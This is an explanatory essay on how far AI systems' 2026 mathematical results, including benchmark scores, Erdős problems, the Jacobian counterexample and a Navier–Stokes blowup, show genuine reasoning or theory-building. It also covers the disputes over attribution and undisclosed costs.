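### Does a high score show deep reasoning?

The February results prompted Litt to write an essay about AI and mathematics, in which he argued that benchmark scores predict less about models than they would about people. Models have read far more mathematics than anyone, and this broad knowledge can let a model solve a problem that would require deep reasoning from a person. Solving such a problem is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a person of being good at other things that need deep reasoning, perhaps including theory-building.

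Suppose, for illustration, that people who reason deeply solve a certain problem 50% of the time and other people solve it 5% of the time. If half of the people who attempt it reason deeply, a correct solution raises the probability that its author is one of them from 50% to 91%. Suppose also that a model with very broad knowledge would solve the problem 60% of the time if it reasoned deeply and 40% if it didn't. Starting again from 50%, a correct solution raises the probability that the model reasoned deeply to only 60%.

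One solution would then be weak evidence of deep reasoning, but many together would be stronger evidence. With ten independent problems like this one, a score of exactly nine would be about 26 times as likely from the model that reasons deeply as from the one that relies on knowledge alone. The score would not separate the two models if knowledge alone were enough to solve nine problems out of ten. Litt's argument therefore depends on how many such problems a model can solve with knowledge alone.

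Knowing a published proof helped a lot with a June problem about Möbius bands, which are made by twisting a strip of paper and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had proved that the strip's length must be more than √3, or about 1.73, times its width. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it on and off for about four. For First Proof he posed a related problem about strips made of triangles that can stretch or shrink in certain ways, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. Three of the four systems passed, all by adapting his published proof, in places line by line. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years.

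The contributors' estimates of difficulty also did a poor job of predicting which problems the systems would find hard. For six of the June problems, the contributors gave a rough time that a person had needed or would need:

| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar's new geometric object | a few hours | 4 |
| Maps between four-dimensional boxes | two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
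| Symmetries that a computer can calculate | several days | 3 |
| Algebras built from graphs | two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |
| A heat equation with random noise | four to five weeks | 1 |
| Greene and McCoy's lattices | four to five months, including work on the wider conjecture | 2 |

The number of passes does not generally fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as it would if models and people found the same things hard. Six problems with rough estimates are not much evidence, and other differences between people and models could produce the same pattern. Still, the pattern fits Litt's view that a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to what a model needed to solve it.

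Another June problem goes against a simple version of his argument. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov in effect asked about a vote in which each voter independently says yes with probability p, and the voters' weights add up to 1. For which values of p is the chance that the yes voters hold at least p of the total weight always at least p, however the weight is divided among the voters? With three equally weighted voters and p = 0.4, at least two must say yes to reach 0.4 of the weight. This happens 35.2% of the time, less than 40%, so 0.4 fails.

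Milojević and Sudakov solved the problem for very small p by connecting it with an old conjecture about sums of numbers. They thought that spotting this connection took wide knowledge more than great technical skill, which should favour a language model, but no system spotted it. ProofCouncil derived a criterion that was, apart from a trivial rescaling, a special case of the conjecture. It did not recognise this, so it missed a published theorem that would have helped. It still passed because it proved some cases that the referees considered new.

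ProofCouncil's solution to the problem about the heat equation is also hard to explain as copying. The equation describes heat spreading along a rod with random noise and a sudden push whenever the temperature is zero. The problem was to decide whether its long-run behaviour could settle into more than one pattern. The contributors had needed two groups to solve it, one with an idea about long-run behaviour and another that could prove the estimates. ProofCouncil used a known tool in a different way and proved a stronger intermediate result than they had. Knowledge of both areas surely helped, but the referees judged the proof novel as well as correct.

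The October scores don't show how far knowledge alone can take a model, because GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil could both search the web and may have got better at finding relevant work as well as at reasoning. Results on open problems, such as the Riemann proof, are more informative because no published solution exists for a model to adapt. In late October OpenAI also announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that experts could only begin to work out what these two results mean, since OpenAI had just released the proofs.

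If these results hold up, models can do much more than adapt a proof of a closely related theorem, because specialists who knew the relevant literature had worked on these questions for decades without success. But a model trained on many fields might combine techniques that no single specialist knows, so Litt could still be right that models need less deep reasoning than a person would. His argument seems to be a good reason not to interpret a model's score as we would a person's, but it gives little support to the idea that models hardly reason at all.

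In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 open problems within the standard budget. People have already failed to solve those problems, so a person who could solve all of Tier 4 might not do any better. The contrast between the model's results on the two benchmarks is therefore weak support for Litt. Benchmarks with known answers include only problems that somebody has managed to solve, and First Proof also limits the length of the human proof. Even a perfect score on such tests would be little evidence that a model could solve problems that need a much longer argument, or that it could have found the questions itself.

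## Open problems solved by AI up to August 2026

Between April and August 2026, AI systems settled several problems that specialists had tried for decades to solve. The problems required quite different kinds of ideas.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2n such pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős found more by picking a longer distance between grid points and shrinking the grid until that distance was 1. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. A distance of √1105 gives 32, because 1105 = 65 × 17 is a sum of two squares in twice as many ways. But longer distances need bigger grids, so this method gives only about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs,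 for some constant c.

The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, every large enough set of n points would have fewer than n^(1+δ) unit distances. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant multiple of n^(4/3).

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and gave a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The shorter proof starts by treating each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. In these numbers, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length 1. Each prime that splits supplies more of these steps.

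The model replaced the numbers a + bi with larger systems called number fields. Each one adds the roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures its size. Erdős's grid uses a field of degree 2. The shorter proof has four steps:

1. Take a sequence of fields of degree 2f, with f growing without limit, in which one ordinary prime such as 101 always splits into f pairs of factors. Choosing k factors from each pair, with repeats allowed, gives (k + 1)^f combinations.
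2. These factors are not always numbers in the field. The combinations fall into at most h classes, and comparing combinations within a class does give actual numbers one unit from zero. Some class must contain at least (k + 1)^f/h combinations.
3. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to construct endless sequences of fields in which h grows no faster than C^f for a fixed C. A large enough k therefore leaves at least u^f unit steps, with u as big as the proof requires.
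4. The whole numbers of each field, divided by a fixed number, form a regular lattice in 2f dimensions. Keep the lattice points in a region of fixed width, of which there are at most B^f, and project them onto the plane. Each point that isn't too near the edge has at least u^f others one unit away.

If, for example, there were n = 1,000^f points and each had 2^f neighbours at unit distance, each point would have about n^0.1 such neighbours, however large f is. In Erdős's grid the dimension stays at 2, and the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

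The shorter proof gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014114. According to ScienceAlert, Sawin's arrangement starts to produce more unit distances than the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points.

Most of the steps had appeared before in work on other problems. Number theorists had used a similar argument about classes, and coding theorists had built lattices from the same sequences of fields. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow. Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explained that people had little reason to try this because the method only reproduces Erdős's bound for any fixed field, so nothing suggests that a different field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree.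 He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody can test this now, and Tsimerman's experience counts a little against it. But Wood points out that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, since most experts thought the conjecture was true.

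Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, without hesitation. He was still relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If k bits of hints are enough to find the proof in time t, its difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since the expert could instead try all 2^k possible hints. For the disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances would need a much longer list. He admitted he was speculating, and he saw no clear sign that models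 explore possible hints less efficiently than people do.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers in which other researchers use the idea on other problems, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Thomas Bloom, an author of both that paper and the *Remarks*, was more reserved about what the original result taught geometers, because it gave them none of the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the original conjecture would probably have required.

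### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no member divides another, as with the primes or {4, 6, 9}. In 1935 Erdős proved that the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of such a set stays below a fixed limit. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are large, the sum cannot be much more than 1.

In April 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof. Earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). The model worked directly with the whole numbers, although Terence Tao noticed that its solution implicitly linked them to probability in another way.

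Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues made this link explicit in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). Their method starts from a textbook identity. If each power of a prime p has weight log p, the weights of all the prime powers that divide n add up to log n. For example, the prime powers that divide 12 are 2, 4 and 3, and their weights, log 2, log 2 and log 3, add up to log 12.

Dividing the weights by log n turns them into probabilities for a random walk that goes from n to n/q, where q is one of the prime powers. From 12, the walk goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. If the walk starts from a far larger number, chosen at random in a suitable way, its chance of passing through a large number a is close to 1/(a log a). For the members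 of a primitive set, these chances add up to at most 1, which gives the bound in the conjecture.

Both the identity and random walks are old, but Alexeev and colleagues say that mathematicians seem to have overlooked the combination since 1935. The combination also settles a second conjecture from 1966, gives a short proof that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set, and resolves a revised version of a conjecture that specialists had considered a "master theorem" for the area. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Jared Lichtman, one of the paper's eight authors, called the model's argument a "Book Proof". The term refers to a book Erdős imagined, in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

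Developing a method that makes many problems easier is part of theory-building. However, the model had been asked to solve only one problem, and the eight authors describe their method as "suggested from" its output, so some of the method's generality is probably their work.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map has an inverse near every point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant must have a polynomial inverse everywhere. Several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs, but each contained a subtle error, according to Monash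 Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives its three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The two-dimensional case is still open.

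Anyone can check this result in minutes, but a blind search would have been very unlikely to find it. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, 120 each. Their Jacobian determinant can have 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant term must be zero. The 360 coefficients must therefore satisfy 1,329 equations, a count that *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) attributes to Tao.

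It is unclear what idea led to the counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the answer (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding a counterexample, later showed how someone could have found one with very elementary mathematics (2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

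By 23 July David Speyer had noticed that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Several points can share an image because several tangents can pass through one point. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended this idea to every dimension above two. Claude may have found the map through a similar structure or through a well-guided search, and the map is consistent with both.

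Knowing whether a conjecture is true or false can be a large part of settling it. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture, which concerns averages of polynomials over random inputs, implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false once the Jacobian conjecture was disproved. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found a four-variable counterexample after being told, in a single prompt, that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample might exist. This fits Gowers's suggestion that being told to "look for a counterexample" can be worth far more than one bit of information.

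### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, which an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced before its release:

- In geometry and coding, tighter limits on how densely spheres can fit together in high dimensions, tighter limits on the size of error-correcting codes, and the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.
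- In algebra, a group that is not sofic, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which said that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them.
- In computer science, new lower bounds on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent (a relative of the determinant), a theorem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once, and a proof that finding even roughly the nearest point of a lattice is hard.
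- In combinatorics, results on two conjectures about how many lines a graph can have without containing certain patterns, and a lower bound for a many-colour version of the Ramsey numbers described earlier.

At least six of these are proofs of general statements, so the AI successes of 2026 were not only counterexamples. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. People worked with Astra to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI says the arguments came from the model. Lean can be used to check that they are correct, but not to determine who contributed which idea or how much was already in the literature.

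The result about groups led to an argument over that. A group is *sofic* if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired. Each element is assigned a permutation, the permutations combine as the elements do at almost every point, and the permutation for every element except the identity moves almost every point. For example, the integers under addition are sofic. If N points are arranged in a circle, the number a can stand for a rotation by a places. Rotating by 2 and then by 3 is the same as rotating by 5, and when N is large, each of these rotations moves every point. Mathematicians had asked since about 1999 whether every group is sofic.

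*A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) explains how OpenAI's proof produces a group that isn't sofic. The central proposition concerns a large group built in a particular way around a subgroup with a rigidity condition called property (T). The large group can be sofic only if another subgroup inside it passes a stricter test, which requires every finite part of that subgroup's multiplication table to appear exactly in some finite group. Thompson's group V, which rearranges strings of 0s and 1s, fails this test, so the proof only needed a large group of the right kind with V inside it. Groups that resemble V almost never have property (T), but the model used groups of matrices over the Leavitt algebra, which have property (T) and are closely related to V.

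The proposition builds on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Two mathematicians had independently noticed the link between Leavitt algebras and Thompson's groups in 2004. OpenAI at first claimed that nobody had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, but withdrew the claim two days later. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Francesco Fournier-Facio said that the company's mathematicians had tried to attribute ideas correctly, but that those handling its publicity had not cared about being fully accurate. In the same article, Stephen Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising an argument from his 2016 paper for its sphere-packing proof. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small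 updates to its paper.

Poor citation is a serious complaint, but it has little bearing on how inventive the proof was. In his own paper, Fournier-Facio judges the statement of the central proposition to be more novel than its proof. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the proposition, but they might not have thought of it, because most of the countless ways to strengthen the earlier result are false or useless. He attributes the model's success to its ability to try many statements with little effort.

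Here the model found the key statement itself, whereas First Proof gave models the statements to prove. People had still posed the final, well-defined problem, but choosing a useful intermediate statement is closer to theory-building than proving a given statement is.

Other mathematicians have used the proposition. Fournier-Facio saw an early version of the proof on 31 July and by the following evening had posted a construction that keeps the proposition and avoids Leavitt algebras. On 7 August Kun and Thom published another family of examples that builds on it. By October mathematicians had found more exotic non-sofic groups, as in *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026).

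### Counterexamples, borrowed techniques and new frameworks

Schneier on Security put the Jacobian result among the counterexamples and the unit distance result among the applications of known techniques. But the unit distance result is a counterexample too. One label describes what the model produced and the other describes where its ideas came from, so a result can have both:

| Result | Counterexample or example | Technique from another area | Use to others so far |
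|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | yes | yes, number theory | disproofs and bounds for related problems |
| Problem 1196 | no | partly, random walks | a method that settles several conjectures |
| Jacobian conjecture | yes | unknown | counterexamples in higher dimensions, after people explained it |
| Non-sofic group | yes | partly, matrices over Leavitt algebras | a proposition that yields more such groups |
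| Sphere packing | no | unclear, uses an argument from a 2016 paper | unclear |

None of these results is a new framework on the scale of Galois's. Problem 1196 and the non-sofic group are the hardest to classify as theory building or problem solving, because both involve familiar ingredients, but in each case the model's work led to a general tool that others then used on different problems.

A lot of admired human mathematics recombines known ideas. Erdős brought probability into graph theory when he coloured lines at random, and Kolmogorov and Sinai took entropy from Claude Shannon's information theory. Fournier-Facio describes his own construction of a non-sofic group as a rather standard argument. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing techniques, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had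 missed. If recombining known ideas never counts as new theory, all this work is excluded too, and the rule can't show that models lack something that most mathematicians have.

Physics World suggests a better test of a framework, which is whether it keeps turning up in different branches of mathematics and other mathematicians adopt it. By this test, the method for problem 1196 and the proposition about sofic groups are small successes, although nearly all their uses so far are close to the original problems. Applying the test takes time, as it did with Galois's groups.

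There is another reason not to conclude too much from the lack of a framework. Litt observed that clever arguments have rarely settled well-known open problems, which more often need new theory, but he suspected that models would soon reveal many more exceptions. If models first solve the problems that can be solved by recombining known ideas, their early successes will contain little new theory, whether or not they could build any.

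### Unreported failures and a fixed set of problems

All these cases are successes that someone chose to announce. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, summarised in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tao complained that companies seldom disclose their failures, costs or how much people helped, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. This last problem had already embarrassed OpenAI after one of its vice-presidents announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, reported that the model had only found answers that other people had published.

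Senén Barro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, questioned the cost of Astra's ten results in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* (2026). He compared quoting the $2,000 figure to a lottery winner mentioning the price of the winning ticket but not of all the others. This doesn't make the proofs any less correct, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out a success rate from them.

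A fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty. A Google DeepMind team ran an agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements in one Lean collection, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Many of those problems were obscure, so Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the resulting set of 68. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help, and gets one attempt with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

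GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one with a counterexample and one with a proof. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the total to five:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
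| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} or {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra disproved this.

If only successful attempts are counted, these solutions seem nearly as cheap as OpenAI's ten, which cost about $200 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. An announcement can therefore leave out a large amount spent on failed attempts, though we can't infer from this how much OpenAI spent. Bloom deliberately chose hard problems, and any that models had already solved, such as unit distance, were ineligible.

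Epoch's rules also make the problems harder, because the model has to formalise its proof within the budget. OpenAI's proof about unit distances is 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical writing. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two earlier results. Epoch AI mentions another that is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because a deep theorem had to be derived from scratch. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it could not write out in Lean within the budget.

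For the same reason, its failures on the other 63 problems are not good evidence that those problems need new theory. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark page, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

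## The Navier–Stokes claim and OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Four weeks later the company published hundreds of manuscripts on other open problems. These results are the strongest challenge so far to the view that AI systems only apply known methods, because people had expected some of the problems to need new mathematics. Navier–Stokes may have been closer to a solution than its reputation suggested. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed it would be the next of the seven to be solved.

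### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means each piece keeps its volume. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed.

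Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the institute's official description, which lists four statements. Proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. C and D say that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C could both be true, because A is only about fluids with no outside force, so the problem is not strictly a yes-or-no question, although Smithsonian Magazine (2026) describes it as one "in its simplest terms."

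OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. If it has, the prize problem is solved as written, but nobody yet knows whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, so some may feel OpenAI used a loophole.

Including the force also changes what a solver has to do. Anyone can choose a velocity u and a pressure p, then use the equation to calculate the force f that would produce them. The hard part is choosing a velocity that becomes infinite while the other terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, note that OpenAI's force is exactly the remainder from such a calculation. The result is therefore existential,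 like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but presenting it takes 166 pages instead of three lines.

### 88 hours and 10,000 agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found the proof. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since late August and decided to try it on all the problems still open. They set up groups of agents, which were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups worked on statements A and B, and others on C and D.

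The staff also gave agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and produced a proof that an Euler flow can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

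About 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the cost at several million dollars. He estimated that this was about 1,000 times what the company had spent on earlier mathematical results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*.

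So people decided which problem should get most of the computing power and arranged for ideas to move between groups. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results. If so, the mathematics came from the agents, but the staff did some of the work of a research supervisor.

### How the proof works

Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, rewrote the second half of the argument for human readers, after covering the first half in an earlier paper. They claim no original mathematics. The proof builds the flow in four stages:

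1. Start with a vortex that collapses towards a point. If s is the time left before blowup, its radius shrinks like s^(1/2), its length like s^(1/2 − h) and its speed grows like s^(−1/2 − h), where h is a small positive number.
2. Calculate the force that would sustain this vortex. Part of it becomes infinite in a shell around the vortex's axis.
3. Add rapid, short-lived ripples inside the shell. They carry momentum that replaces the infinite part of the force.
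4. The ripples introduce smaller errors, so correct these with more ripples, and repeat without end. The remaining force fades to zero at the blowup faster than any power of the vortex's size, which makes it smooth.

The vortex's energy stays finite even as its speed grows without bound. The energy of its core is proportional to the speed squared times the radius squared times the length, which comes to s^(1/2 − 3h). This goes to zero as s does, because h is below 1/100. The length shrinks slightly more slowly than the radius, so the vortex becomes thinner relative to its length, and OpenAI compares it to spaghetti.

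The ripples work because they can carry momentum even though they move the fluid nowhere on average. The momentum a flow carries depends on products of velocities, which can have a nonzero average even when the velocities average to zero. For example, a wave a·cos θ has average 0, but its square has average a²/2.

The ripples can't carry momentum in every direction, though. A ripple has to obey the equations, at least approximately. The vortex amplifies it by shearing it, then viscosity damps it, and this limits the directions in which it can carry momentum. The proof uses two families of ripples with different directions. Multiplying a ripple's strength by a factor *a* multiplies the momentum it carries by *a*², which is never negative, so the ripples can only supply combinations of the two directions with nonnegative weights. These combinations form a cone, and the vortex in stage 1 has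 to be designed so that the momentum it lacks lies inside the cone.

The later corrections avoid this restriction by adding a small ripple v to a large one w. Since (w + v)² = w² + 2wv + v², the square changes mainly by 2wv, which can be positive or negative. If w is 10 and v is 0.1 or −0.1, the square changes from 100 to 102.01 or 98.01. The intended change is +2 or −2, and the extra 0.01 becomes part of the error for the next round.

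Lei and Ren trace much of this to earlier work. Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi had used oscillations to produce a required average momentum in Euler flows, as part of a technique called convex integration. Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol later used the technique to show that the Navier–Stokes equations can have several weaker, less smooth solutions from the same starting flow. Other researchers had studied how a background flow amplifies short waves. The ripples in OpenAI's construction also have to follow the dynamics of a particular collapsing vortex, a requirement that those earlier uses of convex integration did not have and that the cone expresses.

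The cone is probably the closest thing in the proof to a new concept. It turns a vague aim, finding a vortex that ripples can rescue, into a condition one can check before adding any ripples. But it is tailored to this construction, and the follow-up work has mostly reused the finished solution. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) bring the fluid to rest in a tiny region of any smooth flow and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup there. Their argument shows that forces causing blowup are in a certain sense very common, but it requires no knowledge of how the original solution works.

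Constantin and colleagues proved that in any construction with the same main features as OpenAI's, the force cannot be zero near the point of blowup. The force also cannot be real analytic, a stronger condition than smoothness under which a function's values in a small region determine it everywhere. Removing the force would therefore require a substantially different flow. They relied on properties stated in OpenAI's manuscript and did not claim to have verified its proof.

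In September, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Lei and Ren have done much of that rewriting and simplified some steps. Their account suggests that the proof contains a mechanism people can understand and might adapt, though it was hard to find in OpenAI's manuscript.

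### Whose approach was it?

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years looking for blowups with an outside force, while most researchers in the area worked with computer-assisted proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method as an "infinite cascade" of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, but the layers together blow up.

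Infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, if layer k has the force 4^(−k) sin(2^k x), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total is finite. Differentiating each layer once multiplies its size by 2^k, so the sizes become 2^(−k), which still have a finite total. Differentiating again gives every layer size 1, and the sum no longer converges. For the total to be smooth, the layers must shrink fast enough that the sum converges after any number of derivatives. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) reports that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's force for the Euler equations had roughly one and a half derivatives.

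Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who found the Jacobian counterexample, spent about a year extending this work with the help of several language models. In August 2026 they obtained an Euler blowup with a smooth force. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind it. This is a fairly clear example of models helping to carry out a plan that people had made.

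Buckmaster and Alpöge hoped to reach Navier–Stokes by the same route. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on the forced version only after hearing of their progress. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying that the pair had put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked about this, OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but he says he got no answer about whether the model had been trained on their sessions.

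Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely.

The dispute matters here because it affects which ability the proof is evidence of. If the model learned the method from the drafts, it showed great skill at completing a human research programme, but if it devised the method itself, it did something much closer to building theory.

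No leak was needed to choose a forced blowup, though the mechanism that produces one is a separate question. Statements C and D mention a force, and OpenAI gave them to some groups of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published reasons to think that a force would help. The rumour may have mattered more as a reason to try the problem. OpenAI says it helped inspire an effort that cost millions of dollars, and the company would probably not have spent so much if it had thought the problem hopeless.

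The evidence about the mechanism favours OpenAI. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported on the day of the announcement that the Navier–Stokes solution followed a similar method to the pair's. Two months later, after working through the details, Lei and Ren distinguished the two methods. Both amplify oscillations and need a force, but they use the oscillations differently. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, like Alpöge and Buckmaster, use each layer of the flow to amplify a finer one, while OpenAI's ripples supply the momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks.

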